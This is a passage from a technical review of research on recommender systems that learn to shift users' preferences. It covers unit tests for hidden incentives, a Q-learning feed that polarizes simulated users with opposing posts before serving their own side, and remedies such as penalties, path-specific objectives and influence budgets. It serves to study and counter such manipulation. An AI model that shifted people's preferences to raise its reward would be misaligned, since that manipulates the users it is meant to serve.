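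The examples also assume that designers know every reward function and the rules by which preferences change. The paper argues that this assumption strengthens its conclusion, because a person's reward functions still conflict even when designers know all of them. In practice, designers would know less. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people's stated preferences depended on how the researchers asked. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Even the initial preferences that a frozen model records may therefore depend partly on how the questions were asked.

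Three of the eight objectives, and the paper's definition of influence itself, also need a well-defined policy of doing nothing. Inaction is easy to picture for an assistant that can stay silent, but a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If designers instead took an existing feed full of clickbait as the baseline, the reader's disillusionment would count as the natural course of her preferences, and the constrained objective would require the new feed to disillusion her too.

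## Simulated recommenders: whether learners act on the incentive

Carroll and colleagues could work out the best policy in each of their problems because they had specified every reward and every way preferences could change. A recommender in training doesn't have this information. It adjusts to the scores it gets, and may never find a sequence of items that would raise its scores by changing someone's preferences. To find out which learners discover such sequences, researchers have trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences respond to recommendations by a known rule.

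### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Auto-induced distributional shift is Krueger and colleagues' term for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A news site can cause such a shift by changing its readers' interests, or by driving some readers away and keeping others. Either may leave it with readers whose clicks are easier to predict, although only the first changes anyone's preferences.

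In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed to the learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

An incentive is "hidden" when it is present but not revealed, meaning that the learner behaves as if it did not exist. The designers may know about the incentive, and may have hidden it on purpose by training only on immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues worry about a designer who doesn't realize that some detail of the training method is hiding an incentive, and who might reveal it by changing that detail. A causal diagram doesn't show this risk because it doesn't include the learning algorithm.

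### Two unit tests

A large recommender may leave its users' tastes unchanged because the incentive to shift them is hidden from it, or because it is too small, has had too little training, or failed by chance to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

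In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step, instead of having variance $\sigma^2$. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes $\sigma^2$ from it at the next step, so over many steps it lowers the total whenever $\sigma^2$ is more than 0.25. A learner that makes such predictions fails the test, because it has made its task easier instead of predicting well.

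The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1, so steady cooperation earns 0 per step and steady defection earns −1/2. The designers set the learner to give future rewards no weight, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the learner gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face next, as a feed does when it shows a reader something she doesn't yet like.

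Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. They used gradient descent for the prediction task and REINFORCE for the game. REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval of a few steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Although the loss and rewards were unchanged, learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals.

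For example, suppose one learner cooperates and another defects throughout a ten-step interval. Selection counts only the last step, on which the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns −1/2. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though defecting at any step would have earned it more on that step.

Failures occurred even when the interval was one step long, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because of a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. In an example based on theirs, five learners all cooperate and earn 0 until one begins to defect. It earns 1/2 on its first defection, and selection copies it over one of the others. But each defector earns −1/2 from its second defection on, less than the cooperators, and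 selection replaces both defectors within a few more steps.

They ran two further experiments to separate these mechanisms. In the first, REINFORCE replaced population-based training and optimized the total reward over each interval, and learners failed only when the interval was longer than one step. The second used Q-learning with no weight on the future and no selection among learners, which leaves only the correlation. The learner failed in ten of thirty runs overall, and in three of the five runs shown in the main text. In those three, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

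Q-learning failed because it averaged the rewards that had followed each action. Defecting gives a high reward once, after a run of cooperation, but low rewards when repeated. If the averages for the two actions are close, repeated defection can lower the average for defecting until the learner goes back to cooperating. This happened only when the first state was set to "cooperated" and the learner started with one made-up memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment proves that a learner can fail with a nominal horizon of one, but it isn't evidence that such failures are common.

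The results with population-based training are more relevant to deployed systems, because a company that tests several versions of a feed and keeps the best one also selects among learners, though far less often than population-based training, which does so every few steps.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, in a fixed rotation. A learner that cooperates then improves the situation for the next learner to arrive. Since selection compares learners with one another, helping a rival lowers the cooperator's own chance of surviving.

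In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time. The method requires the copies to be interchangeable and not to affect one another, which is easy to arrange in a game with two moves.

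### The news simulation

Krueger and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to a recommender, a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. When a user arrives, a small neural network predicts what she will click on and chooses an article for the top of the page. Her type's loyalty then rises or falls according to its interest in that article, and its interest in that type of article increases.

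The network learns only to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, once with ordinary training and once with selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose and the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The site typically had a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

Every recommender in this simulation changes its users, because the rule raises their interest in whatever appears at the top of the page. To test whether learners exploit this change, we have to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection had shifted their users more than ordinary ones, but at low accuracy they had shifted them less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive.

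The pattern held for other rates of change as long as user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers conjecture that if interests change too quickly, the recommender has to keep relearning its task, and selection has less chance to favour learners that exploit the change.

Context swapping did not help here. It left the shift about as large under selection, and it hampered learning when there was no selection. The copies of the site soon have different readers, so what works on one may not work on the next. (Farquhar and colleagues later used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives.)

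### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that these learners don't resemble leading recommenders, many of which use deep Q-learning (Q-learning with neural networks). They begin with a causal diagram of the usual design, in which the state is a record of recent recommendations and clicks.

That record leaves something out. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice follows politics, while Bob's friends appear in the photographs. The site's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about the federal government. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node $\theta_t$ for interests that the record doesn't capture. Recommendations can change these interests, which gives the path

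$$A_t\to\theta_{t+1}\to S_{t+2}\to R_{t+1},$$

where $A$ is a recommendation, $S$ the record and $R$ the reward for a new click.

They define user tampering in two stages. Tampering is learnable if the recommender could increase its expected reward by influencing the hidden interests. A recommender exploits it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect interests.

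Their experiment has three sources of political posts: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. A "strong left" user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. A "moderate left" user starts by clicking on 30% of left-wing posts, 25% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the rest. The centrist's rates stay the same whatever the recommender shows, but whenever a left- or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on posts from their own side goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75.

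Each session lasts 30 posts. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click, and later clicks count almost as much as earlier ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with simple Q-learning, without a neural network, because this method provably converges on the best policy. Deep Q-learning might have settled on a harmless policy because it failed to find one with a higher reward.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which helped it identify the user. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on but which strengthened the preference for left-wing ones. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user then clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user what he already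 liked. The same phases appeared with users it had not been trained on, including one who started at 50% for left-wing posts and 5% for the others.

An illustrative calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the strong left user's click probability for left-wing posts by 1.1. The first one loses 0.3 clicks immediately and adds 0.04 at every later step, so it raises the total if at least eight steps remain. Showing only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks in 30 steps. A recommender that knew the user's politics could get about 18 by showing seven right-wing posts first, which is enough to raise the click probability for left-wing posts to its maximum.

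Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a much cruder recommender, which picks sources at random for the first ten steps and then sticks to whichever has earned the most clicks per post. Its total reward was similar to the trained recommender's. They think this makes the result more worrying, because training converged on the polarizing policy every time they repeated it, even though other policies would have earned nearly as much.

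But the crude recommender also polarizes users, because about a third of its random posts come from the opposing side, so it doesn't cleanly show what happens when users are left alone. With the same factor of 1.1, it would raise the strong left user's click probability to about 0.55 and get about 13 clicks. A recommender that used seven steps to identify the user and seven to polarize them would get about 14. The totals may therefore be similar because a recommender can get much of the gain from polarization by accident.

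Testing for exploitation as defined requires a second training run, in a world where posts don't affect interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead infer exploitation from how the trained policy behaves. The inference is fairly convincing, because showing a run of right-wing posts to someone just identified as left-wing has no other obvious explanation, and because the recommender did nothing similar to the centrist. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used different simulated users and also found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted preferences when it wasn't penalized for doing so.

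### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that when a recommender changes its user, this is transition tampering rather than reward tampering, even though the user's clicks determine its reward. In reward tampering, an agent alters the parameters of its own reward function, which have an intended setting that the agent's actions don't affect. A recommender's reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and it stays the same when a user's tastes change. The user is part of the environment, so a change in tastes changes how the environment responds.

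The difference matters because most of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues analysed require the hidden parameters to have no direct effect on later states, but a user's interests determine the clicks in the record. Designers could meet this requirement by removing every trace of past clicks from the record, but the recommender could then no longer learn which recommendations worked.

One remedy, scoring recommendations by a frozen preference model, could still work in principle. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that nobody knows how to learn a detailed enough model or how to update it for interests that develop independently of the feed. A user who became interested in politics on her own would still see little of it. This practical objection is weaker than the argument against the other remedies, because a stale model serves the user less well but doesn't restore the incentive to change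 her. They conclude that there is no quick fix. They suggest, but did not test, keeping reinforcement learning out of the part of the system that represents the user, while other parts plan ahead on behalf of content creators or society.

### How much planning adds

Removing the incentive to shift preferences would achieve little if a recommender that only follows its users' tastes changed those tastes almost as much as one that plans to change them. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Its simulated users have opinions between 0 and 1. At each step, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of the neighbours' opinions, the recommended item's position and the user's own initial opinion. Everyone sees the same item, and engagement falls with the squared distance between the item's position and each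 user's opinion.

One recommender shows the average of current opinions. The other has an exact model of how opinions change and plans 50 steps ahead. Over 1,000 random networks of 20 users, the planner always did better, but only marginally, and it shifted opinions only slightly more. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average user's opinion ended up 0.5% away from where it would have been without a recommender. The largest shift was about 92% under both recommenders. Most of the influence in these networks was therefore a by-product of recommending rather than a result of planning.

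The two recommenders performed differently in a network with one stubborn extremist whom the other users ignored. Neither could move him, but the planner could move everyone else towards him by showing them content closer to his views, after which a single item would suit them all. Its long-run engagement loss was 57% lower than the other recommender's, and it shifted opinions 24.9% more on average. Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real system could achieve this, since it would have to infer how stubborn each user was. Still, the example shows that planning can produce a large gain in particular networks even when its average gain is small.

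Influence without planning can also be severe. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a recommender shows people content that matches their current opinions, and opinions above 0.5 move towards 1 while those below move towards 0. Occasionally showing other viewpoints weakens this effect but reduces engagement. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) examines a learner that explicitly assumes that preferences are fixed. It estimates a single preference vector from users while its recommendations are changing their preferences.

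*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) treats recommendation as a planning problem with no end date, and lets the platform put explicit weights on engagement, stable preferences and polarization. Step 3 of the argument fails for such a recommender, because its objective includes a term for changes in preferences.

### Language-model users and changing norms

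Newer simulations model users in far more detail. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate about 5,000 office-product shoppers and 20,000 toy shoppers. Each has a profile based on a real customer's purchase history, a memory of recent choices and a summary that the model rewrites every five rounds. In each of 15 rounds, each shopper picks one of five recommended items and explains why, and the recommender then retrains on everyone's choices.

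The range of product categories that each shopper saw shrank in almost every setting. Recommendations to different shoppers also tended to converge, though the amount varied widely. For office products, two shoppers' lists in the last round overlapped by an average of 22% with one conventional recommender and 6% with one that uses a language model to generate item codes.

Yang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning so that differences would come from the recommenders' architecture. Training did not reward a recommender for what shoppers would choose several rounds later. The study also measures what shoppers see, which can narrow while their preferences stay the same. Shoppers must pick something from every list, so they can't respond to a dull one by leaving. The study provides evidence about feedback loops but leaves open whether a learner would exploit simulated users this detailed.

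Tomašev and colleagues simulate how well a population keeps up as the values favoured by social conditions drift over time. Each of the 1,000 people has values with 60 dimensions and a personal assistant. People adapt to the conditions, copy their neighbours and explore at random. The assistants don't optimize anything, but they draw people back towards a record of their past values.

The model still illustrates how little an accurate estimate can reveal about influence. For one person under steady drift at speed $v$, without neighbours, the distance between the person's values and those that conditions favour settles at

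$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $w$ is how fast the person adapts, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $\lambda$ is how fast its record updates. The distance between the person's values and the assistant's record settles at $v/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. With the simulation's default values ($v=0.002$, $w=0.05$, $\lambda=0.1$), the record is always off by 0.02. The person lags by 0.04 if the assistant exerts no pull, by 0.08 at the default strength of 0.1, and by 0.24 at a strength of 0.5. Someone who checked only the record's accuracy would find the same small error in all three cases.

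After a sudden change in conditions, people whose assistants influenced them strongly adapted more slowly. They also kept using those assistants, because trust in this model depends on how well an assistant matches its user, and both were out of date in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues count every delay as a loss, since their model assumes that conditions always move in a direction people should follow. They acknowledge that holding on to older values could protect people against harmful change.

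### The rule by which users change

The simulations make different assumptions about what happens when a right-wing reader sees a left-wing post. In the news simulation, the post increases the reader's interest in left-wing posts. In the networks of Sprenger and colleagues, it pulls the reader's opinion to the left. In the experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, it strengthens the reader's preference for right-wing posts. A recommender that learned to polarize users under the third rule would, under the first, increase their interest in the other side's posts.

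Each rule has some basis in research on people. Krueger and colleagues cite findings that repeated exposure makes a false news story seem more accurate, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cite evidence that seeing many opposing views can make people more partisan. The simulations apply one such finding to every user and every item. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes instead that people notice their preferences shifting and ignore some recommendations to protect them. If users respond this way, a recommender that gives up clicks for a week to build a new taste might never recover those clicks.

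One advantage of writing the rule by hand is that the experimenter knows an opportunity exists, and so can tell whether a learner found it. The unit tests therefore compare training methods on an incentive that is certain to be present, and population-based training revealed that incentive where ordinary training did not. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly show that Q-learning can discover a plan with an unprofitable first stage, at least for five simple users and sessions of 30 posts.

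Simulations of this kind cannot establish how often a recommender could gain by shifting real people's preferences. The gain depends on how much one item changes a reader's preferences and how far they can be shifted, and the researchers choose both numbers before training begins. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which reviews this literature, warns that modelling choices strongly shape the results.

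## Tests of remedies: penalizing induced shifts or ignoring them

Designers who can't measure how much a recommender would gain by shifting preferences can still change its objective. They can penalize it for the shifts it causes, or compute its score as if those shifts had not happened. Researchers have tried both in simulation.

### Learning how preferences move

To penalize a recommender for the preference shifts it causes, designers have to predict those shifts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues learn to predict them from records that platforms already keep. At each step, a user sees a slate (a list of recommended items) and picks one item. A vector $u_t$ represents her preferences and a vector $x$ represents an item. Her engagement with the item is $u_t^\top x$, which increases as the item better matches her preferences.

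The log contains slates and choices but no preferences, so the method assumes a rule for how choices depend on preferences. The probability that a user picks an item is proportional to the item's share of the slate times $e^{\beta u_t^\top x}$, where a higher $\beta$ makes choices less random. A neural network takes the history so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts this distribution into a probability for each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit what users chose, without requiring anyone to specify how preferences change.

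Designers can then test a new recommender in simulation before releasing it. The recommender picks a slate, the program draws a choice from the predicted probabilities and adds both to the history, and the cycle repeats. Designers average many runs to predict how preferences would change over time. Another network estimates a user's preferences at the start of the log, so designers can also estimate how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender from the start.

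The assumed choice rule is the weak point, because different beliefs about preferences can imply the same choices. In the paper's simulations, the predictions were slightly worse when the rule was moderately wrong, and worse still when it was more inaccurate.

### From two distances to a weighted sum

Designers who can predict preference shifts still have to decide which ones to penalize. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues name a few "safe shifts", courses of preference change that they trust, and penalize departures from them. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences $u_0$. They call this choice very crude because people routinely change their minds.

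The other is the course her preferences would take with a recommender that picks at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would use the course a user would choose if she knew all the available content and fully controlled how her preferences developed. No such user exists, but random slates at least remove the recommender's influence over what she sees.

They measure the distance between the course under a policy $\pi$ and a safe course by engagement:

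$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi}-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item she picks under $\pi$. The formula takes the items she chose and asks how much less she would have liked them with the safe preferences.

Let $E$, $E_0$ and $E_{\text{rnd}}$ be the total engagement with those items, measured by her current preferences, her initial ones and the ones she would have had with the random recommender. The two distances are then $E-E_0$ and $E-E_{\text{rnd}}$. Subtracting them from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, gives

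$$E-\nu_1(E-E_0)-\nu_2(E-E_{\text{rnd}})=(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)E+\nu_1E_0+\nu_2E_{\text{rnd}} .$$

If $\nu_1+\nu_2<1$, dividing the objective by $1-\nu_1-\nu_2$ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives $E$ plus multiples of $E_0$ and $E_{\text{rnd}}$. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues set both multiples to 1, which corresponds to $\nu_1=\nu_2=1/3$. Their penalized recommender therefore gives equal weight to live feedback, a frozen preference model and the natural-shifts objective.

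Under the penalty, engagement that exists only because the recommender changed someone's preferences counts in $E$ but not in the other two terms, so at equal weights the recommender still gets credit for a third of it. That may be enough to make shifting worthwhile. In the click example, each shift item now lowers all three terms by 0.1 but still adds 0.002 to $E$ at every later step. Showing one is worthwhile when more than 150 steps remain, compared with 50 without the penalty. Over 1,000 steps, the best plan is still to open with 150 shift items. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ would have to add up to about 0.95 for the planner to stop shifting the reader's taste.

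The distance also misses changes in how much she likes things she never picks. If a feed of local news made her lose interest in opera, $D$ would stay the same.

### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they would know the users' true preferences. In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Users' preferences start at around 130° and shift towards preferences that would give them more engagement with the feed they expect. Users expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current slate.

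Users choose less randomly near 80°, and especially near 270°, which raises engagement. A recommender can therefore gain by leading users to 270°. The researchers designed the users this way so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that not all real settings would have this property.

The log held 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each. The recommenders that produced it mostly picked at random, either from all content or among slates concentrated on one kind. The table gives results for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users, with engagement measured by their true preferences:

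| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-term reinforcement learning without a penalty produced the most engagement and gathered users in one region of the circle. The items they chose there had zero net value by their initial preferences. The penalty kept users closer to both safe courses but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss the paper calls slight. The penalized recommender's items scored higher by initial preferences than by current ones, so the distance from the initial preferences was negative and the penalty on that distance became a small bonus.

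The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained on that same sum. The rise shows that reinforcement learning can find a policy that does fairly well on all three scores. The simulation can't test whether the sum is a good measure of users' interests, so it can't establish whether they are better off.

A company would probably not want to train an unproven recommender on its users, so the researchers repeated the test with training confined to the learned simulator. On the true users, the sum was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the penalty still helped despite the simulator's errors. The simulator ranked the two recommenders correctly. Its estimate for the penalized one, 15.15, was close to the true sum, but its estimate for the unpenalized one, which moved users further, was 7.17, more than double the true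 sum.

### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid specifying which preferences are desirable. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their main example is a user's preferences. Another is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid influencing deliberately. They call everything else robust state. The system may change the robust state to raise its score, but it should not use the delicate state as a means to an end.

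A path-specific objective puts this into practice in four steps:

1. The designers pick a default action, $\bar a$.
2. They predict the course that the delicate state would take after that action. Call it $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
3. For each action $a$ the system could take, they compute the total score as if the delicate state followed $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ whatever the system did.
4. The system learns to take the action with the highest such score.

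The imputed course of the delicate state replaces its real course wherever that state has an effect, including on behaviour. This also blocks the path through behaviour, which a frozen preference model can leave open.

The modified diagram has no path from the action to the delicate state, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on that state. Farquhar and colleagues also say that such a system does not intend to affect the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this. Intention is distinct from an instrumental control incentive, but it also requires a path from the decision through the variable to the utility, so cutting the path rules out both.

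In the click example, neither a path-specific planner nor a planner scored by a frozen model ever shows a shift item, but the penalty with equal weights removes none of the 150 shift items.

Designers can obtain the default course of a user's preferences by simulating a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how preferences normally develop, or holding preferences at their present value. With the last option, the system starts again from the user's actual preferences at each decision, so it follows changes that have already happened instead of serving the original preferences indefinitely.

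### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path takes too long, so the reward is small. The short path is fast, but a person stands in the way, and the agent can barge that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
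| Take the long path | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent computes its score as if the person stayed on the short path whatever the agent did. Under that scoring, the short path is worth nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

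A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked, since barging and then taking the short path would total −1. Designers can easily write that penalty here because they know that pushing people into rivers is bad. The method is meant for cases such as preferences, where designers can't specify as precisely what would be bad.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. These random actions sometimes made it barge, and once the person was in the river, it deliberately took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for barging. They argue that we often want a system to respond to the world as it is.

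The same behaviour is harder to accept in a recommender. Suppose a feed with a path-specific objective shows random items to learn about its readers, and some readers come to love celebrity news as a result. The feed will then serve them celebrity news. It has no incentive to cause or prevent such accidental shifts.

### Less change in the news simulation, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a site may win loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to alter what people care about. They left the ordinary training unchanged and modified the score used to decide which recommenders to copy and which to replace. It now used imputed interests instead of the users' actual ones.

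The tests covered all three kinds of default course: interests under a random recommender, interests that follow an assumed rule, and the initial interests. Over 100 runs of each version, all three reduced the change in users' interests by similar amounts, though the random-recommender version reduced it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

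Users' interests still changed. Even a completely random recommender changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changes them faster because it shows each user the same topic more often.

Such side effects are why Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be *stable*, so that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but withstands fumbling, or even use as a mallet. A single example can show that something is unstable, but they know of no way to prove stability, which they regard as an empirical matter of degree. Users' interests in the news simulation are clearly not stable.

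The engagement penalty can also miss such by-products. If a reader already likes chess best, and a random feed would not change that, showing her chess scores better on all three terms of the penalized objective, even if a month of it would make her an enthusiast.

### Changes people would welcome

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that both remedies ignore what people think of their own preferences. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because disliking them feels like missing out. They call such attitudes meta-preferences and argue that only these can distinguish a welcome shift from an unwelcome one.

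A recipe site could help a user who wants to like mushrooms by showing more and more tempting mushroom dishes. Under the penalty, each dish loses points based on the user's initial preferences, just as it would if the user didn't want to change. Under a path-specific objective, the dishes lose clicks today, and the objective gives no credit for the taste they create. Neither objective rewards the site for helping, although a path-specific objective at least doesn't penalize a welcome change that happens as a side effect. This is a serious limit for some products because, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out, beneficial influence may be the main value of a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant.

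Ashton and Franklin suggest predicting how a recommendation would change a user and asking for her consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They concede that a recommender might then change her meta-preferences, which would make the later shift look legitimate. They believe meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but they leave open how easily a system could change them, and they report no experiment. If consent raised the system's score, the system would have an incentive to influence whatever determines consent.

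### The dispute over baselines

Researchers studying side effects, such as a robot damaging its surroundings while doing a task, had already debated which baseline to measure a system's effects against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines.

One baseline for the penalty is the starting state. Penalizing any departure from it also penalizes changes the agent did not cause, so the agent gains by preventing those changes. The paper calls this interference. For example, if a feed were penalized whenever a reader's preferences moved away from her initial ones, it would have a reason to withhold articles about schools after she had a child.

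Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This avoids interference but can produce offsetting, where the agent undoes its own work. In the standard example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The robot then puts the vase back, because the vase would have stayed on the belt without it. A language tutor with a similar penalty might help a student pass an exam and then try to dull her new interest in the language.

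The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it never penalizes the effects of one action twice and never penalizes inaction. Counting an effect only once can be a drawback when the effect is a lasting change in preferences. In the click example, each shift item permanently raises the reader's click probability by 0.002. A weight of 0.95 per unit is enough to deter the planner if the penalty applies to that difference at every later step, but the weight has to be about 950 if the penalty applies only once.

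Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that offsetting is sometimes desirable. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. A feed that has made a reader anxious should likewise be able to calm her down. They also note that doing nothing can be dangerous when a system is driving a car. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline, and that designers still have to say which effects are bad, even though designers use such penalties largely to avoid having to do so.

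Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues promising but consider random slates an inadequate baseline. How weak this baseline is depends on the content pool. Suppose half the items in the click example are shift items. A random recommender would then bring the reader to her ceiling of 0.90 in about 300 steps. The planner's schedule is 277 clicks away from her initial preferences but only about 22 from this "natural" course, so the penalty would treat nearly the whole shift as natural. The random recommender in the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also moved most users towards 80°.

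The baseline matters less for a path-specific objective, because the system gains nothing by moving preferences toward the baseline and so has no reason to interfere with preference shifts or offset them. This may be why all three default courses gave similar results in the news simulation. A poor baseline still does harm, because the system then scores items by preferences the user doesn't have.

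### A model that could also serve manipulation

The remedies differ in how much designers must know about how preferences change. Holding preferences at their present value requires estimating current preferences and how they affect behaviour, but not forecasting how they will change. Both methods that use a random-recommender baseline require that forecast. The penalty of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also requires an estimate of each user's initial preferences.

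A model that predicts how recommendations change people can also help a company change them. In the experiment, the unpenalized recommender trained only in the learned simulator achieved an engagement of 6.40 with the true users, more than the 5.71 of the next-step recommender trained directly on those users. The items users picked with the unpenalized recommender scored −1.24 by their initial preferences.

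A recommender trained on 10,000 short histories, without interacting with users during training, learned to shift users' preferences in ways that increased its reward. The simulated users were simple and were designed so that shifting their preferences would increase the reward. But a company with real logs and other priorities would only have to leave out the two terms in the objective that discourage such shifts to train a similar recommender.

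### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit instead of a price. Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy and $d$ a measure of distance between preferences. The gap at step $t$ is the distance between the average preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

A policy is admissible only if

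$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le B\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t .$$

$B$ is the influence budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit at each step. Unlike the engagement penalty, the budget applies to preferences themselves, so the chess reader's new enthusiasm would count against it even though her old preferences favoured showing her chess.

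A budget can also provide a bound that holds for every policy, which the defence of the stationarity assumption lacked. In the click example, if $\theta$ is the click probability and the baseline has no shift items, a budget of 20 limits the planner's gain to about 19 clicks, as would a cap of ten shift items.

The formula compares averages, so if a policy is equally likely to push someone to the left or to the right, the two shifts can cancel and use none of the budget. Also, $\delta_{\max}$ caps the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. A system could therefore open the whole permitted gap in a single step. To limit speed, the constraint would have to apply to the change in the gap from one step to the next.

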